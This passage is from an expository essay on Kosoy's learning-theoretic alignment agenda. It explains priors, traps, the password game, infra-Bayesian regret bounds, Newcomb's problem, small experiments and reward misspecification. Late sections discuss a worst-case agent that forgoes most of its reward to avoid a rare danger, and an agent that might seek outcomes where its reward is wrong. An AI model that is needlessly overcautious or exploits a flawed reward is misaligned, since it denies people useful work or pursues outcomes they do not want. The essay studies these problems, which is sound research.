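A learner that can use the fact that the machines are separate needs only 12 tables of 20 rows each, or 240 rows. At each step it sees one row from every table, so in 2,000 steps it would see each row about 100 times if the visits were evenly spread. Planning also splits by machine, because the best policy for the factory is to follow the best policy for each machine. If the machines are identical, a language that can express repetition can describe the factory with one table and an instruction to use it 12 times. This description is shorter still, so a prior built on the language would favour it, and the learner could pool its observations from all the machines.

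Researchers in reinforcement learning already exploit structure like this with *factored* MDPs, which describe a state by many variables that depend on each other only loosely. But a short description does not guarantee easy planning. If each machine's wear also depended on whether its neighbours were running, the description would still be short, but the agent could no longer plan for one machine at a time.

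In the worst case, even writing down the policy is infeasible. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* proves that for some MDPs with short descriptions, the size of the policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the MDP. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which most complexity theorists believe. A fast planning method would itself be a short description of the policy, so under the same assumption these MDPs have none. Kosoy needs a language too weak to describe such worlds but strong enough to describe ours, and there is no guarantee that one exists.

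She suggests three candidates, which may have to be combined. *Compositional polytope-MDPs* are the closest to the factory example. This language has one operation for joining parts that do not interact and another for arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. The hierarchy would let a learner treat hourly wear on a machine separately from yearly changes in demand. It also offers a way to define instrumental value, the worth of something as a means to an end. For example, a machine in good condition at closing time earns nothing that night but makes the next day better. A computer can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, so the language meets the planning requirement. Kosoy leaves to future research both regret bounds for the language and the additional operations it will need because parts of the real world interact.

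*String machines* would let a learner exploit how a complicated process is built from simple ones. The language consists of diagrams in which wires carry information between boxes. In the basic case, each box is an *automaton*, a device with a finite number of internal states that reads symbols one at a time. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats every 30 symbols would have to store the first 30 symbols, which takes at least 2^30, or about a billion, states. Thirty automata with fewer than 100 states each could instead check one position in the cycle each, with another box to check that all of them found a match.

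This matters because the resources needed by earlier algorithms for learning automata grow with the number of states, as Cataltepe and Kosoy point out in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024). They want a measure of complexity that grows with the length of the description instead. One version of the language can express any computer program, so it needs limits to avoid bringing back AIXI's problem. The framework previously had no general way to bound running time, and a machine's output could grow exponentially with its input. Cataltepe and Kosoy attach a measure of size to the objects the machines work on, which lets them state such limits. Their results cover only deterministic machines, and they do not supply the planning and learning algorithms that an agent would need.

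*Infra-Bayesian logic* combines logic with probability and would let a learner use general rules that leave most details open. For the factory, one such rule might be that a machine never breaks down in the hour after a service. The rule can leave other hours open because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis need not specify every probability. This is the least finished of the candidates. Technical problems have kept Kosoy from fully defining the version she would prefer, and the version she has defined seems less natural for describing environments. There are hints that the logic's simplest form may be easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

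### A choice between heaven and hell

The learning requirement excludes worlds with irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls *traps*. Suppose that in environment 1, action A leads to heaven, where the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to hell, where it gets 0 at every step. In environment 2, A leads to hell and B leads to heaven. The agent chooses once and cannot go back.

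If the agent picks A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. The two add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the environments. For example, an agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 500 over 1,000 steps in both. A useful regret bound must grow more slowly than T, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. No policy can achieve this in both environments, because the agent must choose before it has learned anything.

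Both environments are short programs, so the Solomonoff prior contains both. AIXI therefore has no regret bound over its own hypotheses.

A Bayesian agent can still make a decision. With a prior weight of 0.9 on environment 1, it picks A and expects to lose only 0.1T. But if it is in environment 2, it loses everything and learns of its mistake too late to correct it. Believing in a trap that does not exist can also do lasting damage. If the prior gives enough weight to the hypothesis that pressing a certain button leads to hell, the agent never presses the button and never finds out that it is harmless. Its caution prevents it from collecting the data that would correct its prior, unlike in the curve example, where a sixth data point could correct a bad prior.

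Traps also make planning much harder. Even with a handful of hypotheses, each a small deterministic MDP, finding a policy close to the Bayesian optimum is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

People still manage to live with traps. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that evolution has given animals warning signals, such as the human fear of cliff edges, but only through many deaths. The commenter says scientists do better because they use well-supported theories to predict dangers and test uncertain theories with the cheapest and safest experiment available. This is a fair description of how people cope, but it depends on having some warning, and there is no warning in the choice between A and B.

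One of Kosoy's own proposals is similar in spirit. The agent starts with actions it knows are safe and uses them to discover others. Its designers then compare it only with the best policy limited to the safe actions the agent could have discovered. With a rich prior, however, the agent can only be approximately sure that a new action is safe.

### The password game

Excluding traps is not enough to make a good regret bound possible. Suppose an agent types 0s and 1s at a terminal, which checks the entry after 20 digits. If the entry matches the password, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays there. Otherwise the terminal clears and the agent starts again. No mistake is permanent, since an agent that knew the password could always reach the rewarding state within 39 steps by finishing a wrong entry and then typing the right one.

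The rules of the game take a fixed number of bits to describe, and the password adds only 20 more. A bound polynomial in the description length would seem reasonable, because this length measures how much the agent has to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved roughly this kind of bound for bandit problems, in which actions don't affect later situations.

But a wrong password rules out only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates. On average the agent needs about 524,000 attempts, or 10.5 million steps, to find the right one. A policy with the password built in would need 20 steps.

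For example, this defeats a proposed bound under which regret is at most the description length times the *diameter* times √T. The diameter is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart, which is 39 here. In the table, the description length is that of the password alone, and T is the time needed to try half of the candidates.

| Password length | Candidates | Steps T | Proposed limit on regret | Expected regret |
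|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 10.5 million | 2.5 million | 7.9 million |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 22 trillion | 15 billion | 16 trillion |

Multiplying the limit by 4 would be enough for 20 bits, but 40 bits would require multiplying it by about 1,100. No constant works for every length, and neither does a higher power of the description length, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Since no learner could do better than guess, Kosoy attributes the problem to the usual form of the guarantee rather than to the agent.

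### Structured and random information

A bound that grows exponentially with the description length would be far too loose for environments that are complicated but still learnable. If an environment had 1,000 bits of regular laws and a 20-bit password, the bound would contain a factor of 2^1,020, even though the agent might learn the laws quickly.

Kosoy's proposal starts from the fact that regret depends on what the hypotheses treat as random. If the prior contains 1,048,576 hypotheses, one for each password, the agent's regret is measured against a policy that enters the correct password on the first try, and comes to about 10 million. These hypotheses can be replaced with a single one, that the password is drawn at random. Even the best policy for that hypothesis has to guess, so an agent that guesses efficiently has no regret. The agent behaves the same way and has the same expected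 reward in both cases.

The first version treats the password as *epistemic* uncertainty, which the agent should remove by learning. The second treats it as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which the agent can only take into account. The second seems right for a password. But if all uncertainty were treated as aleatoric, the bound would guarantee only that the agent does as well as possible on average over its prior, which is the weakness Kosoy wanted to fix in AIXI. She therefore needs a principled way to decide which uncertainty to treat as epistemic and which as aleatoric.

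For this she borrows *sophistication* from algorithmic statistics. A description of the environment that is close to the shortest possible can be split into a program that halts on every input and an input for that program. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that allows such a split. The program contains the structure, and the input contains information with no pattern. In the password game, the program is the rules of the terminal and the input is the password, so lengthening the password from 20 to 40 bits hardly changes the sophistication.

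Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that is polynomial in the sophistication and exponential only in the amount of random information. For the environment with 1,000 bits of laws, the exponential factor would fall from 2^1,020 to about 2^20. She has not proved such a bound. The definition also needs care, because the split between sophistication and random information depends on how close the description has to be to the shortest possible one.

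The idea may also give a reason to reconsider time limits. The seed of a pseudorandom generator is like a password, since it has no structure and an agent can find it only by brute force. Kosoy has since conjectured that a time-limited Solomonoff prior might be workable after all, if the guarantee allowed for a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the seed. This would need a theory of sophistication for learners with limited computing time, which does not yet exist.

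### Specification and existing systems

None of the four requirements mentions a neural network, an optimiser or a training set. They are standards that a prior can fail to meet, unlike λ, which every network has.

Kosoy cannot yet say whether any existing system has the bias she specifies. In an interview with Petillo, she said that neural networks may succeed because they learn some class of hypotheses that captures much of the real world, but that nobody has a mathematical description of this class. To show that a transformer already has the right bias, researchers would have to find that description and then prove that planning and learning are feasible for the hypotheses in the class. An estimate of λ provides neither the description nor the proof, because it describes the neighborhood of one solution on one distribution of data.

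## Infra-Bayesian agents and their regret guarantees

A frugal universal prior would not fix AIXI's third defect, which is that the real world is too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel have proved that infra-Bayesian agents satisfy regret bounds whenever one of the agent's partial descriptions of the world is true.

### An agent smaller than its world

In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have an exact model of its true environment. First, an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, but the world contains the agent and much else. Second, an exact model of a world that includes the agent would lead to a paradox of self-reference, because the agent could look up its own next action and then do something different.

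A reader of Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) objected that a learner can sometimes recognise a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a single query is enough to identify the function. If every point in the network is linked to every other, the first function returns the number of points and the second returns 1. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

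If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment any weight, its predictions eventually match what happens, at least along the course of action it follows. This theorem doesn't apply when the true environment has no prior weight. Gelb illustrates this with a learner that assumes that a series of coin flips comes from one coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation.

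But suppose the runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails. It favours heads for the first 11. The same happens in every later run, so the learner favours the wrong outcome about a third of the time, however much data it collects.

Agents can do worse than this. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical essay on the theory, describes an agent with two actions, one that always incurs a loss of 1 and one that incurs no loss. All its hypotheses treat the observations as independent coin flips. The agent takes the first action as long as the observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the second when the pattern breaks. With a fair coin the pattern soon breaks, and the agent's total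 loss is only 2 on average. Its regret is tiny under every hypothesis it has. But if the observations alternate forever, it loses 1 at every step. A larger hypothesis class would rule out this behavior but allow similar behavior tied to more complicated sequences.

A Bayesian learner can sometimes learn to make some correct predictions even when the truth is not among its hypotheses. The essay also reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on a sequence in which every second bit is fixed and the rest may follow no computable pattern. A predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior still learns the fixed bits, even when no hypothesis matches the whole sequence. Their paper left open whether the predictor also learns a noisy version of the rule. Kosoy uses nearly the same example to motivate infra-Bayesianism, so her case against ordinary Bayesian learning is mainly that it has no general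 guarantee when the truth is outside its hypotheses, not that it always fails.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the rule about every second bit without constraining the other bits. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is convex (it includes all weighted averages of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). Here the set contains every distribution under which the rule holds. Requiring convexity and closedness is harmless, because adding averages and boundary points to a set leaves its worst case unchanged.

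Credal sets come from the older theory of imprecise probability, which economists also use. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces them with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is the named colour. People usually value bets on the two colours equally but value bets on the second urn less. No single probability can account for this, because if red has probability q in the second urn, the two bets are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100, so the bets can't both be worth less than $50, the value of a bet on the first urn. But if a credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40 in its worst case.

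The *maximin* rule turns a credal set into a decision. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward that the set allows, then picks the action where this value is highest. If action A has an expected reward between 0.4 and 0.9, and action B between 0.5 and 0.6, the rule picks B because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.4. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over both ranges would expect 0.65 from A and 0.55 from B and would pick A, but that choice depends on the added assumption of an even spread.

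The difference matters most when something in the environment can predict the agent. In an example of Gelb's, a powerful predictor called Omega offers bets on one of two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes his answer has no effect on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines.

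### Learning which partial description is true

An agent with a single credal set can make a decision but has nothing to learn, so an infra-Bayesian learner starts with many credal sets, each serving as a hypothesis. It can give them ordinary prior weights, averaging across hypotheses and considering the worst case only within each one.

Regret needs a new definition, because a partial hypothesis doesn't determine how much the best policy would earn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the guaranteed reward as the benchmark. For a hypothesis M, let v(M) be the highest worst-case reward that any action offers. The regret of a policy over T rounds is then

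Reg = max [T · v(M) − expected total reward],

where the maximum runs over all environments consistent with M. An environment is consistent if, in every round, the distribution of outcomes belongs to the set that M attaches to the chosen action. Within these sets it can change from round to round and react to anything that has happened so far.

For the hypothesis about A and B, v(M) is 0.5, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 500. An agent that always picks A might earn only 400, which would give it a regret of 100. An agent that always picks B has no regret, even if picking A would have earned 900.

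The maximin benchmark is a low standard, but a higher one can be impossible to meet. Researchers who study changing environments usually compare the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. This result does not apply to the maximin benchmark.

To see how learning works, call the hypothesis above M1 and add a second one, M2:

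| Hypothesis | A pays | B pays | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5, from B |
| M2 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.7, from A |

One good strategy is optimism, which means acting on the hypothesis with the highest guarantee until the evidence rules it out. The agent starts with A. Suppose only M1 is true, and A's reward is either 0 or 1 each round, with an average of 0.4. After 50 rounds the observed average will typically be within about 0.07 of 0.4, so the agent can reject M2 and switch to B. By then it has earned about 50 × 0.1 = 5 less than M1's benchmark. The switch could take longer if A's average reward were 0.9 at first and 0.4 later, but the agent would then collect extra reward. While A's running average stays near 0.7, the agent has earned more than the 0.5 per round that M1 guarantees.

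If at least one hypothesis is true, the agent's long-run average reward will come close to or exceed the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. If A always pays 0.7 to 0.9 and B pays 0.5 to 0.6, both hypotheses are true and the agent averages at least about 0.7 per round. If only M1 is true, it averages at least about 0.5. If A pays 0.3, neither hypothesis is true and the theorem gives no guarantee.

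A partial hypothesis can be true of environments far too complicated for the agent to simulate, because it only has to be right about what it specifies. This is how infra-Bayesianism handles nonrealizability. But the strength of the guarantee is limited by the agent's most informative true hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every environment, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

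### The bound for imprecise bandits

Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis proves a regret bound for bandits, problems in which actions don't affect later situations. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and another road crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the crossing road are unknown constants, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split.

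The usual bandit algorithms don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit algorithms require a fixed distribution of outcomes for each setting of the lights. Adversarial bandit algorithms allow the outcomes to change, but with infinitely many possible settings they require the reward to depend on the setting in some regular way. Here it may not, because drivers might abruptly change their route when a red light gets slightly longer.

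Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic in the same way as the agent that started with A. Among the hypotheses that are still plausible, it picks the one with the highest guarantee and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome has narrowed the list. Over N rounds its expected regret is

Õ( (R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C ),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The other symbols are:

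| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| D_W | Number of independent equations a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome |
| R | Largest size of a hypothesis, in a norm that reflects how strongly it constrains outcomes |
| S | Sine of the smallest angle at which a hypothesis's set meets the edge of the space of possible outcomes |
| C | Difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |

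The bound on total regret grows as √N, so the bound on regret per round shrinks as 1/√N and halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it can cover infinitely many settings of the lights.

The theorem assumes that the hypotheses lie in a finite-dimensional space, that they constrain only the average outcome, and that the constraints are equations. The last assumption excludes the hypotheses about A and B if the agent observes only its reward, because "between 0.4 and 0.9" is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy made this assumption to simplify the proof, but she shows that it can't easily be dropped. In one natural family of inequality hypotheses, regret must grow at least as fast as N^0.8 when the actions lie in 11 dimensions and N^0.98 when they lie in 101 dimensions.

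The √N rate is the best possible in general, though regret grows only logarithmically with N if the hypotheses are separated by a clear gap. The dependence on D_Z may not be optimal, since the bound contains D_Z squared, while the known lower bound is linear. Kosoy proves that R and S have to appear in some form but doesn't know whether D_W does. The thesis counts the rounds of experience an agent needs, not its computing time, and leaves open when IUCB or any other low-regret algorithm can run efficiently.

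### Decision-estimation bounds

Appel and Kosoy replace the linear structure with a more general measure of difficulty, adapted from the *decision-estimation coefficient* that Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A learner has to earn reward while it finds out which hypothesis is true, and the coefficient measures how much reward it must risk to tell the hypotheses apart.

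The coefficient depends on the learner's current estimate of the environment and a small number ε. Some hypotheses agree with the estimate to within ε on the actions the learner is likely to take, so its observations will hardly distinguish them. The learner chooses its action probabilities to minimize its largest shortfall under any of these hypotheses, and the coefficient is that minimized shortfall. If it falls quickly as ε shrinks, a fairly rough estimate is enough for good decisions.

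For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy count a hypothesis as agreeing with the estimate if the estimate lies inside or close to its set. The rest of the set need not be close to the estimate, since a large set can contain many other distributions. They also replace the sharp cut-off at ε with a gradual one, because they could not otherwise prove a bound for hypotheses just beyond ε.

The estimate comes from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. Another bettor makes money when the forecast overestimates the reward. This bettor is needed because a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if the hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with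 the hypothesis but too high.

The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, so the forecasts can't keep straying from a true hypothesis. For K hypotheses, the total error stays below ln(2K/δ) with probability 1 − δ. When δ = 0.01, that bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. These values are close to the corresponding bound for ordinary Bayesian updating. The algorithm can handle a finite list of inequality hypotheses, such as M1 and M2.

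The upper and lower bounds on regret do not meet. Leaving out the error of the estimate, they compare as follows over T rounds:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Some algorithm achieves regret of order | No algorithm can do better than order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | (the result does not apply) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds still determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows like T raised to some power below 1. A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks like some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

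Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two known problems. For Kosoy's linear bandits, they reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z. They also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a bound of Õ(H√(S³AT)). The best earlier bound was Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)), although one factor of H comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are many episodes.

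Their algorithm is not computationally efficient either, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting. Other researchers have such an algorithm for two-player games, but it needs to observe the opponent's moves. Here the opponent stands for whatever the agent has failed to model, so there are no moves to observe.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy regards environments that predict the agent as a special case of nonrealizability, since an agent can't have an exact model of something that is modelling it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because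 the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But agents who take only the opaque box get $1 million, while those who take both get $1,000.

On AXRP, Kosoy explained how an infra-Bayesian agent could represent this. Its hypothesis lets the predictor make any prediction at all, but adds that a false prediction leads to infinite reward. This sounds absurd, but no observation can contradict it, because the agent never sees a prediction fail. The payoffs are then:

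| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following the maximin rule takes one box. A false prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be correct, without having to believe that its choice causes the prediction. Kosoy and Appel later found a less arbitrary way to write the same hypothesis, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the empty set represents an event that the hypothesis rules out. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a general formal treatment of such problems.

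The method doesn't work for every problem with a predictor. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty, so the prediction is never tested. The hypothesis therefore can't rule out a false prediction, and the worst case is $1,000 even for an agent that would have taken only the large box had it been full. Kosoy's condition for success, *pseudocausality*, is roughly that outcomes must not depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero.

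Problems with predictors also show why infra-Bayesians need something more general than credal sets. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950. After heads, an agent that ignores the tails branch will refuse to pay. An agent that updates each distribution in a credal set separately can abandon its best plan in this way. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution: a scale for the probability of the branch the agent is in, and a constant for the value it has secured in the other branches.

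### Experiments on small decision problems

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). They first checked their code on four ordinary two-armed bandits, where an infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis was a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

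They next used a bandit whose first arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second arm pays off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, so past results don't help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents' choices depended on their priors, and some picked the first arm, risking an average as low as 0.3. But each prior put all its weight on one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

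In the tests on Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1, the opaque box held up to $10, and the predictor's accuracy α varied. Taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice on both sides of this threshold. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

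The most informative experiment is a bandit with a possible catastrophe. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world that is all. In a "risky" world the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability, which is sometimes badly wrong:

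| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

These Bayesian agents always took the action that looked best. Others used Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior in risky worlds, where that agent's median regret was still 595.2.

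When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent beat a Bayesian with a bad prior and tied with one that had a good prior. When only 1% were risky, it did much worse than a Bayesian with a good prior. The experiment shows that a robust agent doesn't depend on getting the probability of a risky world right. But it provides little evidence about nonrealizability, because even the Bayesian with the bad prior had the true kind of world among its hypotheses, with a probability of 0.01, though it was slow to find it.

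These problems are also much simpler than anything a deployed system faces, with two actions, a finite set of outcomes and no states that carry over from one step to the next. Aryal and colleagues store each belief as a short list of its extreme points, which works for small hypothesis spaces, but they leave open how to handle large hypothesis classes, continuous states or neural networks. They also say that their agent's regret bounds are still linear in time, so they have not reproduced the √N regret bound in Kosoy's theorem.

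### Too much caution, or too little

The last two rows of the table support the common objection that worst-case agents are too cautious. In a safe world, each pull of the weaker arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls, in runs that seem to have lasted 100 rounds. The agent gave up more than half of the available reward to avoid a danger that was almost never present.

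The agent's caution depends partly on how the designer groups the possibilities. Aryal and colleagues put safe and risky worlds into one set, so the agent had no reason to find out which it was in. If they were separate hypotheses, a low-regret agent would have to learn to use the better arm in safe worlds, and in risky ones it would sometimes suffer the catastrophe while finding out. In the password game, Kosoy similarly has to decide which uncertainty the agent should try to remove, since the mathematics of maximin doesn't determine this.

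The regret bound also allows an agent to be careless when things go well. Regret compares the agent's reward with the worst case, so an agent that is luckier than its hypotheses require can waste the surplus without any regret. Suppose that a bad observation lowers reward by 3, a pointless action lowers it by 1, and the agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen. The worst case is a loss of 3 per step. If every second observation is bad, the observations lower reward by 1.5 per step on average, and an agent that also takes the pointless action every time loses 2.5 but still has no regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* parodies this with an agent that knows hot stoves burn, finds a coin in its pocket, can't explain its good luck and touches the stove to celebrate.

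More informative hypotheses reduce the surplus, and they don't have to be complete. The essay considers a sequence based on the square-free numbers, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. Suppose the observations at these positions are bad, about 61% of the total. No model with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly. But a simple partial hypothesis, that positions divisible by 4 or 9 are never bad, allows at most two thirds of observations to be bad, so its worst-case loss is 2 per step. An agent that always took the pointless action would lose about 2.8 per step. Low regret under this hypothesis therefore rules out always taking that action, whereas an ordinary learner limited to finite-state models has no such guarantee.

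It is unclear how detailed the hypotheses would have to be in the real world. One suggestion is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from unmodelled events, but the averaging period is hard to choose. Any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on how long the agent lives, which breaks the definition of learnability. The essay calls the current guarantees "pretty weak" but better than those of classical theory.

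The hypothesis classes with proven bounds are also less expressive than a real agent would need. Kosoy has shown that an agent can learn any class of finite-state infra-Bayesian models in which it can always reach every state from every other, even when it can't see the state directly. But the result doesn't give an efficient algorithm. The bound for robust decision processes contains a factor of S^(3/2), where S is the number of states. For the factory with 12 machines and 10^12 states, that factor is 10^18. Infra-Bayesianism makes it easier for a hypothesis to be true, but the agent still needs the kind of language for expressing hypotheses that Kosoy hopes to build from string machines and infra-Bayesian logic.

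### When the reward is wrong

Kosoy's interest in these bounds comes from alignment. She told Filan on AXRP that anyone who wants to prove a system is aligned within some mathematical model will have to deal with nonrealizability. A regret bound for partial hypotheses would supply one step of such a proof by showing that the agent reliably earns reward in a world it can't fully model. Another step would have to show that the reward represents what people want.

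The theorems of 2024 and 2025 don't address that step. They assume the agent knows its reward function and can calculate the reward from its action and what it observes. In Kosoy's traffic example, the reward is minus the time drivers spend waiting at red lights. The reward doesn't include pedestrians, so lights that gave them too little time to cross would not add to the regret. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because the agent considers different ways the traffic might behave, but always with the same reward function.

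A small error in the reward adds a limited amount of regret. If the agent's reward is never more than e away from the correct one, the benchmark and the agent's score can each be wrong by up to e per round, so regret under the correct reward exceeds the bound by at most 2e per round. With e = 0.05, that is up to 100 over 1,000 rounds, and more learning doesn't reduce it. If the reward is badly wrong about even a few outcomes, e is large and the bound guarantees almost nothing. An agent that is good at earning reward may also seek out those outcomes.

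A regret bound also limits only the total loss. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but the agent may incur all of it in the first 100 rounds, at 1 per round. The agent can recover from this in a bandit, but the early losses may be permanent in a world with traps.

Even an agent that also treated the reward as uncertain, and planned for the worst case over everything people might want, would need observations that provide evidence about the correct reward. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that human values can't necessarily be expressed in terms of a person's inputs and outputs. If they can't, an agent whose reward depends only on its own actions and observations may be unable to represent what people care about, however low its regret.

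## What each programme means by generalization

In infra-Bayesian agent theory, a regret bound limits how much an agent loses while it learns what kind of world it is in. In singular learning theory, Watanabe's theorem about generalization covers something narrower, the error a learner makes on new data from the same source as its training data. Researchers in both programmes use "generalization" for both of these, and also for how a trained system behaves on data from a different source.

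For example, a program might estimate a room's temperature from two thermometers. Its *in-distribution error* is how far off its estimates are on new days in the same building, with both thermometers working as they did in training. Its *behaviour under distribution shift* is what it does when one thermometer breaks. If the program also controls the heating, and someone installs it in a building it has no data on, its *success in an unfamiliar environment* depends on how quickly it learns how the radiators affect the temperature.

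Singular learning theory has theorems about in-distribution error, and Kosoy's programme has theorems about success in unfamiliar environments. Neither has a general theorem about distribution shift, though researchers in both consider it crucial for alignment.

### Error on new data from the same source

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, compares two probabilities for a new data point: the one the true distribution gives it and the one the learner gives it. The generalization error is the average difference between their logarithms. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, with the posterior as weights. If the truth is among its hypotheses and the number of data points n is large, its expected error is about

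λ/n,

where λ is the learning coefficient. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 0.005, so the learner typically gives a new data point a probability about 0.5% lower than the true one. Twice as much data would halve the error.

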